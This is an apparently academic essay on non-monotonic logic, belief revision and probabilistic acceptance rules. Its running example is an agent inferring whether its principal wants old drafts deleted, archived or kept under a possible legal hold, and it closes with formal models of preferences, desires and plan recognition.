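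Giving up rational monotony affects how an agent handles successive messages. Stalnaker argues that the postulate behind it is a principle about iterated revision, to be accepted or rejected along with DP1. In his proof, applied to the reports, the agent expects S in dollars after learning p and has not ruled out q. If it obeys Vacuity again for the next message, it keeps that expectation when it learns q. By DP1, learning p and then "p and q" leads to the same beliefs as learning "p and q" at once. So the agent must also expect S in dollars if both requirements arrive in one message. An agent that rejects this result must give up one of the two premises. Without DP1, its plan may depend on whether the principal sent one message or two, which is hard to defend when the content is the same. It is better to give up Vacuity for the second message, as Lin's version of the composers does.

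### Explaining the counterexample away

Lin describes two ways to defend the principle of keeping all one's beliefs when new information is compatible with them. The direct way is to argue that the person in the story is irrational. Defenders who think two departures are always worse than one would argue this, and they would have to explain why counting departures is the only acceptable standard.

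The other way to answer the counterexample is to argue that the story leaves out how she learned that Verdi and Satie were compatriots. She must have had some source. She might have heard it from a music teacher, or seen a chart that gives both men the same colour without a key. The defender hopes that however we fill in these details, the complete story will no longer be a counterexample.

Suppose the agent learns q because a file-checking program rejects V and S with the error "currencies do not match", which doesn't specify the right currency. Beforehand, the agent had not ruled out an error. Afterwards, it doesn't know whether to use dollars or euros. The example keeps the same form if we replace q with "the program reported an error", so including the source of q doesn't remove the problem here. An agent may also learn q directly, from a sentence in a style guide.

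The reply works better against other examples. Lin discusses one from Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, in which an agent believes that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone tells the agent that there is a book on the table, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells it that a book *has been put* on the table, it should not conclude this, because the magazine may have been there already. Katsuno and Mendelzon concluded that the second case needs a separate theory of update, for beliefs about a world that has changed. Lin points out that AGM can handle this case if the beliefs mention times, because "not both" was a belief about the earlier moment and the new information is about a later one. In the example of the reports, "she wants B in euros" could likewise mean that the agent was wrong about what she wanted all along or that she has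 changed her mind, and the agent can't distinguish the two if its beliefs have no dates.

Stalnaker's example of two coins raises the same difficulty for DP2 as the request for a French summary. The coins lie in separate rooms. Alice reports that the first shows heads, and Bert that the second does. Then two witnesses who are more reliable than Alice and Bert speak simultaneously. Carla reports that the first coin shows tails, and Dora that the second does. Finally Elmer, the most reliable witness, reports that the first coin shows heads. He says nothing about the second coin, so one should still believe Dora. But if Carla's and Dora's reports count as one piece of information, Elmer's report contradicts it. DP2 then restores the beliefs one would have had if Carla and Dora had not spoken, so one believes Bert that the second coin shows heads.

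Lin's defender replies that the information is "Dora says that the second coin shows tails", not the position of the coin. When the reports are described this way, Elmer's contradicts none of the earlier ones, so DP2 doesn't apply. But Lin observes that it is unclear where to stop. One could go further and count only the fact that Dora uttered certain words as the information. Messages would then hardly ever contradict each other, so a theory of how to respond to contradictory messages would almost never apply.

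*When is an Example a Counterexample?* (Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn, 2013) examines the coins in more detail. It starts with an observer who considers all four combinations of heads and tails equally plausible and who revises lexicographically. After Alice and Bert have spoken, "both heads" is the most plausible combination. After Carla and Dora, "both tails" is the most plausible and "both heads" comes second, ahead of the two mixed combinations. The observer now treats the coins as correlated, although no witness suggested this. When Elmer rules out tails for the first coin, the observer switches to heads for the second coin as well. The paper shows that the observer can avoid this switch by assuming throughout that the coins are independent, and it builds a probabilistic model whose states include the reports as well as the coins.

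They don't think this settles the matter in favour of AGM. In their view, AGM gives its users no guidelines for deciding which features of a situation belong in the model, so it is often unclear whether an example refutes a postulate or merely misapplies it. Stalnaker concluded, more pessimistically, that we can say little of substance about repeated revision unless we explicitly represent information about sources. For software, Stalnaker's view seems right, at least as practical advice. An agent can record who sent each message and which parts of it are independent, and it needs that record whether or not the postulates hold.

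### Rott's shortlist

Hans Rott published a counterexample in 2004 that challenges rules Stalnaker's does not. According to Stalnaker, Rott directs it against six principles, most of them weaker than the one behind rational monotony. Romeijn (2012), in *Conditioning and Interpretation Shifts*, describes the kind of case it involves. A department is about to hire the most suitable candidate, and an observer expects a particular candidate to be hired. He learns that this candidate is on the shortlist, but so are some people he didn't expect. He infers something about the committee's criteria from those names and now expects a different candidate to be hired, although what he learned was compatible with his original belief.

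A version with a principal shows how much is at stake. She will send a client exactly one of three drafts. Draft a is the most polished, draft b is nearly as polished and contains more data, and draft c is rough but has the most data. Told that she will send a or b, the agent expects a. Told that she will send a, b or c, it infers from the presence of c that she cares about data, and expects b. Let A be "a, b or c". Then:

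1. A |~ b, and so A |~ (a ∨ b) by Right Weakening.
2. Cautious Monotony gives A ∧ (a ∨ b) |~ b.
3. A ∧ (a ∨ b) is logically equivalent to a ∨ b, so (a ∨ b) |~ b by Left Logical Equivalence.

But given "a or b", the agent expects a. Cut fails too, because it would derive A |~ a from A |~ (a ∨ b) and A ∧ (a ∨ b) |~ a, whereas the agent has inferred b from A. Both rules belong to system C, which Kraus and colleagues considered the minimum for a logic. If the agent expected a before it heard anything, it has also gone from believing a to believing that a is false, so even the principle against reversals fails.

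The example comes from the theory of rational choice. *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (2019) builds on a formal correspondence between that theory and AGM. New information corresponds to a menu, and the possibilities that remain plausible correspond to the options chosen from it. One standard condition is that an option chosen from a large menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that still includes it. The agent with three drafts violates this condition because it selects b from all three but not from a and b. Another condition is that if the smaller menu still includes any of the options chosen from the large one, only those options are chosen from it. This condition matches rational monotony, and the agent with three reports violates it because "all in dollars" is still available after q, but "all in euros" is chosen as well.

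Choice theorists have long known that people break the first condition for good reasons. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant prefers salmon to steak, but switches to steak when he hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. He dislikes both, but a restaurant that serves them can probably cook a good steak. He learned something about the cook from the menu, just as the agent learned something about its principal from draft c.

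This explanation also suggests the reply. In the passage that Pacuit and colleagues quote, Stalnaker argues that Rott's example does not conflict with the principles, because the conditions for applying them aren't met. The agent learned both that she would send a, b or c and that she was considering c, so both should go on the left of |~. Suppose they do, and the agent then learns that she has decided against c. It still knows that she cares about data, so it should still expect b, as Cautious Monotony requires. Kraus and colleagues answered the objection to Or in the same way.

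Romeijn argues instead that the surprising names change the meaning of "most suitable candidate", and that ordinary updating can handle such changes if the possible worlds include every aspect of the information that matters. Either way, the agent has to model why its principal mentioned an option as well as the option itself.

In his earlier book *Change, Choice and Inference*, Rott took the link between choice and belief as evidence that practical and theoretical reason are one, with practical reason coming first. Olsson (2003), in *Belief Revision, Rational Choice and the Unity of Reason*, accepts the formal results but denies that they have this consequence. The counterexample doesn't depend on Rott's claim about reason, since it requires only that a list of options can be evidence about the person who drew it up.

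Once the agent records what the list revealed, Rott's case gives it no reason to abandon Cut or Cautious Monotony. Stalnaker's case remains a counterexample even when the agent records this kind of information, as the error message example showed. Rational monotony therefore seems like a sensible policy for an agent that can weigh its beliefs against one another, but not a requirement for one that can't.

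### What do people infer?

Psychologists have tested some of these rules on people. Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste studied system P together with rational monotony. Pfeifer and Kleiter studied And, Or and Left Logical Equivalence, and found that people's answers agreed fairly well with them. This doesn't show whether Stalnaker or his opponents are right, because an agent that gives up its conclusion about S obeys all three rules.

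Rational monotony is harder to test than the rules of P, since one of its conditions is that a person does *not* draw a particular conclusion. An experimenter who asks whether V and S will have different currencies has to allow the answer "can't tell", and has to distinguish people who are undecided from those who lean towards yes. The three reports would make a good test, because participants could say what they expect for S after p, after p and q, and after p and not q, and each of the three orders predicts a different pattern of answers. The results wouldn't prove that one pattern is more rational, but they would be useful to an agent that works for people, because a principal who writes "V and S must match" probably expects the agent to draw the conclusion she would draw herself.

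## Do the rules hold when conclusions rest on probabilities?

None of the rules for |~ refers to probability, but an agent's evidence about its principal often comes as frequencies. For example, she may have wanted old drafts deleted in nine of her last ten requests to tidy. An *acceptance rule* turns such figures into conclusions. Under the simplest one, A |~ B holds when the probability of B given A is at least a threshold below 1, such as 0.9. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) calls the idea behind this rule the Lockean thesis.

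Reflexivity, Left Logical Equivalence and Right Weakening still hold, because a statement is always at least as probable as anything that implies it. The other rules of system P fail, and so does rational monotony.

### Where a threshold breaks the rules

The *And* rule, which lets an agent accept two conclusions together if it accepts each one, can fail when acceptance depends on a probability threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the principal has three independent requirements, each with probability 0.95: she wants the old drafts deleted, she wants a summary, and she wants the current report left where it is. The agent accepts each requirement, and any two together at 0.9025, but not all three, whose joint probability is only about 0.857.

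*Cautious Monotony.* In ten earlier requests, she wanted both deletion and a summary eight times, only deletion once, and only a summary once. Each therefore has probability 0.9, and the agent expects both. Now she confirms that she wants a summary. She also wanted deletion in eight of the nine requests with a summary, so the probability of deletion falls to 0.889. The agent stops expecting deletion because it has learned something it already expected.

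*Cut.* If deletion has probability 0.9 given the request, a summary has probability 0.9 given the request and deletion, and she never wants a summary without deletion, then a summary has probability 0.81 given the request alone.

The *Or* rule can fail with a threshold of 0.85. Suppose that eight of ten messages ask the agent both to tidy the folder and to close the project, and in all eight she wants a summary. One message asks only for tidying and one only for closing, and she wants no summary in either. The probability that she wants a summary is 0.889 given a request to tidy, and the same given a request to close, but only 0.8 given that she asked for at least one of them. The rule can't fail this way when the two premises exclude each other, because the combined probability is then a weighted average of the two.

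*Rational monotony.* She wanted the drafts deleted in 90 of 100 requests to tidy. A colleague had opened the folder that day in 11 of the 100, and in 10 of those 11 she wanted the drafts kept. The threshold is again 0.9, so the agent expects that she wants the drafts deleted. It does not conclude that no colleague has opened the folder, because the probability of that is only 0.89. If it then learns that a colleague has opened the folder, rational monotony requires it to still expect that she wants the drafts deleted, although the probability of that is now 1 in 11.

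The failures of And, Cautious Monotony, Cut and Or are much milder than that of Rational Monotony. The *risk* of a conclusion is the probability that it is false, given its premises. When one of these four rules combines two conclusions, the risk of the result is never more than the sum of their risks. So two conclusions with probability 0.9 always yield one with probability at least 0.8. Rational Monotony has no such guarantee, and in the example the rule itself looks wrong, because the agent has learned something that bears directly on what she wants.

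Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, describes a weaker set of rules, system O, that threshold acceptance does satisfy. It includes Or for mutually exclusive premises and a restricted form of Cautious Monotony: if A |~ (B ∧ C), then A ∧ B |~ C. If an agent's whole plan has passed the threshold, the agent can therefore keep the rest of the plan when the principal confirms one part. In the example above, deletion and a summary together had probability 0.8, so that plan would not have passed.

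### The lottery paradox

Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that a threshold can also produce contradictions. *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* (Lin and Kelly, 2012) gives an example with a threshold of 2/3 and a fair lottery of three tickets, one of which must win. Each ticket loses with probability 2/3, so for each ticket we accept that it will lose. The And rule then lets us conclude that no ticket will win, which contradicts the fact that one must. A higher threshold only requires more tickets. According to *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013), about 1/ε tickets are enough for a threshold of 1 − ε.

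An agent could face the same problem with ten folders if it knows that exactly one is under legal hold but not which one. Each folder is free of a hold with probability 0.9. If the agent accepts that each folder is free of a hold and combines these conclusions, it believes that none of the ten is under hold.

*Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) argues that the paradox isn't fatal for someone who never combines accepted statements. Such a person answers "no" when asked whether a particular ticket will win, and "I don't know", with a probability attached, when asked whether two tickets will both lose. This avoids the contradiction but doesn't protect the folders. An agent that goes through them one at a time, concluding that each is free of the hold, will delete the protected documents without ever combining its conclusions. Requiring each new conclusion to be consistent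 with the earlier ones isn't enough either, because the agent would conclude that the first nine folders are free of the hold and that it must be on the tenth.

Lin and Kelly add a problem that can arise at any threshold below 1. Suppose the probability is 1/2 that the user wants the drafts deleted, 1/4 that she wants them archived, and 1/4 that she wants them left alone, and the agent accepts any claim with a probability of at least 3/4. It accepts that she doesn't want them archived and that she doesn't want them left alone. If it may combine these, it concludes that she wants them deleted. She then says that she doesn't want them archived. This raises the probability of deletion to 2/3, which is still below the threshold, so the agent gives up its conclusion after learning that one of the alternatives is false.

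One could set different thresholds for different statements, but Lin and Kelly report that this never fully works with three or more options. Either the problem just described remains, or in some cases the agent doesn't yet accept a conclusion that it would accept whatever it learned about some question.

### Arbitrarily high probabilities

Under the rules of P, the risk of a conclusion is at most the sum of the risks of its premises, so it is small if those risks are small enough. The philosopher Ernest Adams built a semantics for ordinary "if" sentences on this fact, and Kraus and colleagues recognised the logic he had studied as their system P. In his semantics, a default follows from a list of defaults if we can make its probability as close to 1 as we like by making those in the list probable enough. For instance, the risk of "deletion and a summary" stays below 0.1 if the risk of each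 of its two premises is below 0.05.

Monotony fails this test. If one tidying request in a million concerns a folder under hold, deletion can have probability 0.999999 given a request to tidy and probability 0 given a request to tidy a folder under hold. Raising the first probability doesn't help, because holds can always be rarer.

Lehmann and Magidor also obtained rational monotony by using infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. In their approach, A |~ C means that the probability that C is false, given A, is zero or infinitesimal. Learning B can multiply this probability by at most one over the probability of B given A. If the agent had not concluded from A that B was false, the probability of B given A is neither zero nor infinitesimal, so the probability that C is false remains zero or infinitesimal.

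However, the guarantee only covers probabilities that real evidence seldom supplies. Lemos (2014), in *A normative account of defeasible and probabilistic inference*, calls the infinitesimal version very conservative. He points out that 0.9 isn't infinitesimally close to 1, and expects that a reasoner forced to choose would drop the principle. With ordinary numbers, an agent that wants a plan with a hundred parts to have a risk of at most 0.1, and doesn't know how the parts depend on each other, needs a probability of 0.999 for each part. So Adams's semantics identifies the arguments that are safe when their premises are sufficiently probable, but an agent whose premises have a probability of 0.95 still has to add up its risks.

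### Stable beliefs

Hannes Leitgeb keeps a fixed threshold but applies it more strictly. As Mierzewski presents the theory, a statement is *stable* if its probability stays above the threshold whenever the agent learns something consistent with it. The threshold must be at least 1/2. The agent believes the strongest stable statement and everything that follows from it, so the And rule holds.

With a threshold of 1/2, a statement is stable if each possibility it allows is more probable than all the possibilities it excludes put together. Its probability then stays above 1/2 even if new evidence rules out all but one of the allowed possibilities and none of the excluded ones. If deletion has probability 0.6, archiving 0.22 and leaving alone 0.18, "she wants them deleted" is stable, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. With the ten folders, the strongest stable statement is "one of the ten is under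 hold". Any stronger statement would exclude at least one folder that is just as likely to be under hold as each one that remains, so the paradox doesn't arise.

Stability also gives rational monotony. If the agent learns B, and B is consistent with its strongest stable statement, that statement already had to survive B combined with whatever the agent might learn next. The conjunction of that statement and B is therefore stable once B is known, and the agent keeps everything it believed.

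But the Or rule fails. Mierzewski's example is an urn with four red, three green and three blue balls. Applying the same proportions to the drafts gives deletion a probability of 0.4, and archiving and leaving alone 0.3 each. At first, no informative conclusion is stable. If the agent learned that she doesn't want archiving, the probability of deletion would rise to 4/7, above a half, and the agent would conclude that she doesn't want the drafts left alone. If it learned that she does want archiving, the same conclusion would follow by logic. The agent therefore doesn't yet reject leaving the drafts alone, even though it would do so whichever answer it got.

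This is less alarming than it sounds, because the agent will probably just ask the principal a question that a better reasoner might have skipped. A worse problem is that beliefs depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose the probability that she wants the drafts deleted is 0.6 and the probability that she wants them kept is 0.4, so the agent believes she wants them deleted. It then considers whether she wants her summary in English or French, which are equally likely whatever she wants done with the drafts. "Delete, in French" has probability 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 for keeping the drafts, so "delete" is no longer stable and the agent loses that belief.

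The theory does not fit AGM either, although both include rational monotony. In the urn case, the agent learns only "not archive" but comes to believe "delete", which doesn't follow from its old beliefs and the message together. AGM's Inclusion postulate forbids this. Leitgeb's later version, which he calls the Humean thesis, allows beliefs weaker than the strongest stable statement, and so allows AGM revision. But the threshold for belief may then have to change when the agent learns something, and Mierzewski finds it unclear what could justify that change for someone who didn't already want to keep AGM.

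### Comparing odds

Lin and Kelly start instead by requiring that an agent's acceptance rule, which forms beliefs from probabilities, *tracks* conditioning, the usual rule for updating probabilities on new information. A rule tracks conditioning if the agent always reaches the same beliefs whether it forms beliefs first and then revises them, or conditions its probabilities first and then forms beliefs. An agent with such a rule can reason with its beliefs alone, and they will still match the ones it would have formed from the updated probabilities.

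They prove that when a question has at least three possible answers, no sensible rule that tracks conditioning satisfies AGM. A sensible rule, in this sense, never accepts a contradiction and doesn't drop an answer when probability shifts towards it. It also accepts a single answer over some range of probabilities, and over another range accepts only that one of several answers is true.

Lin and Kelly's proposal compares the odds between answers. One answer is more plausible than another if it is more than, say, three times as probable, and the agent believes that the truth is one of the answers that no other answer exceeds in plausibility. Conditioning removes answers but leaves the odds between the remaining ones unchanged, so their order stays the same and the rule tracks conditioning. The order is also a preferential order of the kind that defines system P, and Lin and Kelly show that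 the inferences valid for all such agents are exactly those that P allows.

The following table applies three acceptance rules to the earlier probabilities for deletion, archiving and leaving alone (0.6, 0.22 and 0.18). Conditioning on "not delete" raises the last two to 0.55 and 0.45.

| Acceptance rule | After the request | After "not delete" |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.9 | no conclusion | no conclusion |
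| Stability with threshold 1/2 | delete | archive |
| Odds of more than 3 to 1 | delete or archive | archive or leave alone |

In the last row, the agent at first believes that she wants the drafts out of the folder, either deleted or archived. "Not delete" is consistent with that belief, so rational monotony would require the agent to keep it and archive the drafts. Under the odds rule, the agent gives the belief up, because leaving the drafts alone was implausible only in comparison with deletion. Once deletion is ruled out, the two remaining answers are almost equally likely. Lin and Kelly defend this result with a story about two friends. Someone believes that one of them owns a Ford, mainly because the first has shown car keys. If that person then learns that the first friend doesn't own one, they can reasonably stop believing that either does.

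This is a second reason to doubt rational monotony, after Stalnaker's example of the composers, and it doesn't depend on hypotheses that can't be compared. Mierzewski reads the impossibility theorem as a general tension between Or and rational monotony, since under plausible assumptions an acceptance rule that tracks conditioning can keep only one of them. For an agent that acts on guesses about someone's wishes, rational monotony seems the better one to give up, because it can require the agent to continue with a plan after the main reason for it no longer holds.

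The odds rule also has a drawback. Suppose deletion has probability 0.1 and thirty other readings of the request have probability 0.03 each. Deletion is more than three times as probable as any other reading, so the agent concludes that she wants the drafts deleted, although this is 90% likely to be false. Neither a simple threshold nor stability could lead to that conclusion. Raising the odds threshold helps, but the threshold must grow with the number of readings. To guarantee that a single accepted reading has a probability of at least 0.9, the threshold must be at least nine times the number of alternatives, or 270 here. Like stability, the odds rule also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Lin and Kelly accept this dependence and treat acceptance as relative to a question.

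### Is non-monotonic consequence impossible?

Charles Morgan considers the search for such rules misguided. Morgan (2000), in *The Nature of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, offers several proofs that no rational consequence relation can be non-monotonic. The first assumes only that a rational belief state orders sets of sentences by how believable they are, that the order is transitive, and that adding sentences to a set never makes it more believable. Morgan then requires that a conclusion follow from some premises exactly when, in every rational belief state, it is at least as believable as they are. Applied to the folder, the proof runs:

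1. Suppose d follows from t. Then d is at least as believable as t in every rational belief state.
2. The set containing t and h is at most as believable as t.
3. So d is at least as believable as t and h together.
4. So d follows from t and h.

The proof is valid, but an agent with a defeasible conclusion doesn't satisfy line 1. The agent can see the request and may be certain of t, while it gives d a probability of 0.95. By Morgan's standard, d never followed from t, so there is nothing to withdraw. A threshold rule compares the probability of d given t with a fixed number rather than with the probability of t.

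Morgan's second proof is harder to escape, because it does use conditional belief. A conclusion now follows from its premises if belief in it, given those premises, has a certain property (such as exceeding a threshold) in every rational belief state. Morgan also assumes that supposing something further in a rational belief state yields another rational state. If d follows from t, then belief in d given t has the property in every rational state, including those reached by supposing the hold, h. So d also follows from t and h.

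Morgan's theorem depends on the words "in every rational belief state", which Morgan insists on because logic shouldn't depend on what a particular individual believes. But t |~ d describes what one agent would conclude, given what it knows about one principal, and a rational agent without that knowledge needn't accept it. The rules of P, such as Cautious Monotony, hold for every agent of the relevant kind, whoever it works for. Reasoning with these rules is monotonic, since adding a default to the list never removes anything that P derives from it. Morgan's theorem is therefore compatible with a non-monotonic |~, and rules out only one that is the same for everyone.

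Morgan would instead say that the agent uses ordinary logic throughout but changes its model of the situation when it finds the notice, and that so-called non-monotonic principles are rules of thumb for making such changes. *Real Logic is Nonmonotonic* (2001), a reply in the same journal, objects that treating the assumptions as presuppositions leaves no framework for criticising them constructively, and that an inductive logic based on probabilistic acceptance offers more. That seems right for the tidying agent. If it presupposed that the folder was an ordinary one, its principal will want to know whether it had good enough grounds, and an acceptance rule at least gives her a standard to judge it by. But Morgan is surely right that rules of thumb contain empirical assumptions that need testing. For example, logic cannot establish whether this principal normally wants old drafts deleted.

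### How much is at stake?

Whether the grounds for a conclusion are good enough also depends on what the agent is about to do. Kadie (1988), in *Rational Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, illustrates this with a revolver that has one bullet and five empty chambers. A system that wins a dollar if the gun doesn't fire and loses a dollar if it does should bet that it won't. If the system would lose its life instead of a dollar, it should refuse the bet, although the probability is still 5/6. Kadie therefore treats a tentative conclusion as a decision to bet. The agent should accept a statement for a given purpose if the statement's probability exceeds the break-even point, which is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain.

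For the drafts, assume that the principal wants them either deleted or kept, and count the cost to her in minutes:

| Action | If she wants them deleted | If she wants them kept |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 500 (she rewrites them) |
| Archive | 1 (she deletes the archive) | 1 (she restores them) |
| Leave alone | 5 (she clears them out herself) | 0 |

Deleting the drafts instead of archiving them saves her 1 minute if she wants them deleted and loses her 499 if she doesn't, so deleting is better only if the probability that she wants them deleted is above 499/500, or 0.998. Archiving them instead of leaving them alone saves her 4 minutes if she wants them deleted and loses her 1 if she doesn't, so archiving is better above 0.2. Archiving is therefore the best choice when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.998. At 0.95, she loses an average of 25 minutes if the drafts are deleted, a little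 under 5 if they are left alone, and 1 if they are archived. The exact figures are invented, but the range will be wide whenever restoring a file takes much less time than rewriting it.

So the agent may treat "she wants them gone" as settled when it archives and as unsettled when it considers deletion. This makes it hard to keep a single list of conclusions, so Kadie forbids chaining them. The agent must instead calculate the probability of a combination directly. If fifty independent obstacles could each make deletion a mistake, and each is absent with probability 0.99, they are all absent with probability 0.605. An agent that checked each obstacle separately against a threshold of 0.99 would miss the combined risk.

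*Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* says it makes no sense to bet at odds of 1000 to 1 on a statement whose probability comes from a statistical claim accepted at only 0.99. The agent might calculate from its records that the probability of deletion is 0.999, just above the break-even point. But if there is a 1% chance that the records describe a colleague who used the same account, that figure doesn't justify the bet.

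Raising the threshold isn't always more cautious, either. *Inference Policies* (Lehner, 2013) considers conclusions drawn from not knowing otherwise, such as "if there were a hold, I would know". An agent that reasons this way concludes that there is no hold unless it can conclude that there is one. If the evidence makes a hold 95% likely, an agent with a threshold of 0.9 concludes that there is a hold. With a threshold of 0.99 it can't, so it concludes that there is none.

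Kadie reports Judea Pearl's objection that in daily life, weighing payoffs takes more effort than it is worth. An agent could avoid conclusions altogether by keeping a probability distribution over reward functions, which score how well each outcome suits the principal, but then it would have even more to calculate. Lehner responds by distinguishing how to reason ideally from which policy works well in a given setting. He considers defaults a poor theory of inference because most default systems suffer from some form of the lottery paradox. But he thinks defaults can still be a good policy if the cues the agent relies on are there to help it get things right, especially where a mistake would be harmful; the agent finds out when acting on a false conclusion may lead to harm; and it can reverse its decision before the harm becomes serious.

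Archiving can meet all three conditions. A hold notice in the folder is the right kind of cue, the principal will complain if she misses a draft, and the agent can then restore it. If the archive empties automatically after thirty days, the last condition holds only if she notices within that time. Deletion without a backup fails that condition because the agent can't restore the draft. If the organisation announces holds only by email to department heads, the first condition fails too, because the absence of a notice in the folder no longer indicates that deletion is allowed. The agent can reasonably archive by default, and calculate or ask its principal only before taking an action it can't undo.

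## How can a principal's goals be represented?

So far the agent has treated "she wants the drafts deleted" like any other statement that might be false. But new information often changes what an agent should do without changing what anyone wants. In *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, Dastani and van der Torre give the example of a thirsty agent that goes to the pub for a drink, or to a shop if it learns that the pub is closed. An agent that had stored only "go to the pub" would have no reason to try the shop. So it matters what the tidying agent stores about its principal. Researchers have tried preferences with exceptions, plans inferred from her actions, and probabilities over possible goals.

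### Preferences with exceptions

*Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) ranks possible worlds by how much the user likes them. I(B|A), read "ideally B given A", means that B is true in all the most preferred worlds where A is true. The ranking works as a ranked model with "preferred" in place of "normal", so I(B|A) obeys the rules of system P and rational monotony. The principal can therefore prefer her drafts deleted, I(deleted), but kept under a hold, I(¬deleted|h).

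Together these two preferences imply I(¬h), that ideally there is no hold. This is the fallacy of the prohibited exception again, and an agent that took I(¬h) as a goal might remove the notice. Boutilier similarly derives that someone who would rather not carry an umbrella, but wants one if it rains, must prefer dry weather. His remedy is to divide the basic statements into those the agent controls and those it doesn't, and to give it goals only about what it controls. Somebody then has to classify h correctly as outside the agent's control, because an agent with write access to the folder can delete the notice but can't lift the hold.

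A preference ordering also isn't enough by itself. Suppose the agent hasn't seen a notice but knows that the project is in a lawsuit, and that folders in lawsuits are normally under hold. The best worlds with a lawsuit are still those without a hold, and in those the drafts are gone, so the preferences alone recommend deletion. Boutilier therefore adds a separate ordering of worlds by normality. The agent uses the two in turn:

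1. It draws default conclusions from the known facts, using the normality ordering. Here it concludes that there is a hold.
2. It keeps only the facts and conclusions that it can't influence, which are the lawsuit and the hold.
3. It finds the most preferred worlds where these are true, and adopts as goals whatever it controls that is true in all of them. Here the drafts stay.

Step 2 is necessary because I(A|A) is always true. The drafts are in the folder now, so an agent that treated this fact as fixed would conclude that they should stay there, whatever she preferred. But the agent can't ignore such facts before step 1. For example, a lock on the drafts is evidence of a hold, even if the agent can unlock them.

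If a lawyer then writes that this folder is exempt, the agent withdraws its conclusion about the hold and adopts deletion as its goal. The agent can also change its goal without withdrawing any earlier conclusions, if it learns something that triggers a more specific preference.

This scheme's weakness is that the agent treats its default conclusions as certain in step 3. If there is a 5% chance of a hold, the agent concludes that there is none and never considers how much damage deleting the data could do. Under the losses assumed earlier, deletion wasn't worth the risk at a 95% chance of no hold. Boutilier acknowledges that decision theory would weigh likelihood against desirability here, which his method can't do because the two orderings have no common scale.

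A common scale would be hard to obtain. Boutilier estimates that calibrating a user's preferences takes at least as many questions as there are possible worlds, and 20 yes-or-no features already give over a million worlds. A list of conditional preferences can be much shorter, but the agent then has to infer the preferences that the list omits. Boutilier suggests doing this with System Z, which assumes each world is as desirable as the stated preferences allow. The agent is then indifferent to anything the principal hasn't mentioned or implied.

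Boutilier argues that any assumption other than indifference would impose restrictions that the user never stated, and that without some assumption the agent might be unable to act. In his example, a robot must move some equipment before it can paint a part, but it can't show that any of the three places it could put the equipment is acceptable. The argument is good for this robot but weaker for an agent with an email account, which would be indifferent to sending the drafts to a stranger because nobody had mentioned it. Preferences can also drown under System Z, as defaults did, and Boutilier notes that methods that count violated rules can help here too.

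### Wishes and wants

Boutilier's agent derives its goals from one overall ranking. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason, 2010) instead represents each desire as a separate rule. A *prima facie* desire carries some weight, but a belief or another desire may override it. The desires that remain, *all things considered*, become goals. Thomason compares *prima facie* desires to wishes and *all-things-considered* desires to wants.

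He represents them in Reiter's default logic, with one kind of default for beliefs and another for desires. Suppose the file system refuses to delete anything under hold. The agent then has these rules:

- Desire: given a request to tidy, the drafts are deleted.
- Desire: given a request to tidy, there is a summary.
- Belief: if there is a hold, the drafts are not deleted.

Given only the request, both desires become goals. Once the agent learns of the hold, that belief overrides the desire for deletion, and the only extension contains a summary and no deletion. The agent checks each default separately, so blocking the deletion doesn't also block the summary. The desire for deletion stays on the list, as it should, and can take effect again if the hold ends.

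Beliefs take priority because the agent would otherwise engage in wishful thinking. Thomason's hiker, who expects rain and expects to get wet in it, shouldn't conclude from his dislike of being wet that he will stay dry. But giving beliefs priority doesn't prevent all wishful thinking. If the agent knows nothing about holds except that deletion succeeds only without one, it can infer from her wish to have the drafts deleted that they will be deleted, and therefore that there is no hold. Thomason finds the same fault in an example about someone who wants decaf coffee and concludes that it must be available.

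He solves this by adding plans to the logic. An extension now includes the steps the agent will take, and it qualifies only if everything in it, including the desired outcomes, follows from the agent's beliefs and those steps. The agent therefore needs some reason to believe there is no hold before it can count on deleting anything.

Conflicts can still produce several extensions. If the principal wants both less clutter and a record of how the report developed, Thomason's logic displays both options and leaves the choice to the agent. But he warns against choosing between conflicting *beliefs* by how desirable the results are. If the notice says there is a hold and a colleague says it has ended, the agent shouldn't believe the colleague just because it could then do more of what she wants.

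Neither desire rule covers the case where deletion is impossible. In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) rank the alternatives in a single rule, for example "given a request to tidy, delete the drafts; failing that, archive them; failing that, leave them alone". The agent's *goal* is the first item on the list. Its *intention* is the first item that its beliefs don't rule out, and its *social intention* is the first that is also permitted. If the hold forbids deletion but nothing physically prevents it, the goal and the intention are both to delete, while the social intention is to archive, provided the hold allows that.

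This makes it easy for the agent to explain whether it left the drafts alone because it lacked the means or because it lacked permission. Governatori and colleagues also report that the method has linear complexity, so it needs much less computation than the lexicographic closure. The principal, or somebody acting for her, still has to write the list.

### Inferring goals from actions

An agent can also infer what its principal wants from what she does. In *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, Kautz (1991) gives the observer a library of plans and their steps. Getting a gun doesn't logically imply any plan, so Kautz assumes that the library is complete and every action belongs to a plan in it. If only hunting and robbing a bank involve getting a gun, someone who gets one must be doing one or the other. Kautz also assumes that people are pursuing as few plans as possible.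 If the same person then goes to a bank, one robbery explains both actions, whereas a hunting trip would require a second plan, such as cashing a cheque. The observer therefore concludes that the person is robbing the bank, unless it knows otherwise.

Suppose the tidying agent has this library for its principal:

| Plan | Steps |
|---|---|
| Clear out the folder | select the old drafts, check free storage, delete the drafts |
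| Hand over to the lawyers | select the old drafts, write an inventory, send the drafts |
| Buy more storage | check free storage, place an order |

It then watches her work:

1. She selects the old drafts. She must be clearing out the folder or handing it over.
2. She checks how much storage is free. Clearing out explains both actions, so the agent concludes that she is about to delete the drafts.
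3. She writes an inventory. Only the handover includes this step, and no single plan includes all three actions. The agent has to assume two plans, the handover together with either clearing out or buying storage.

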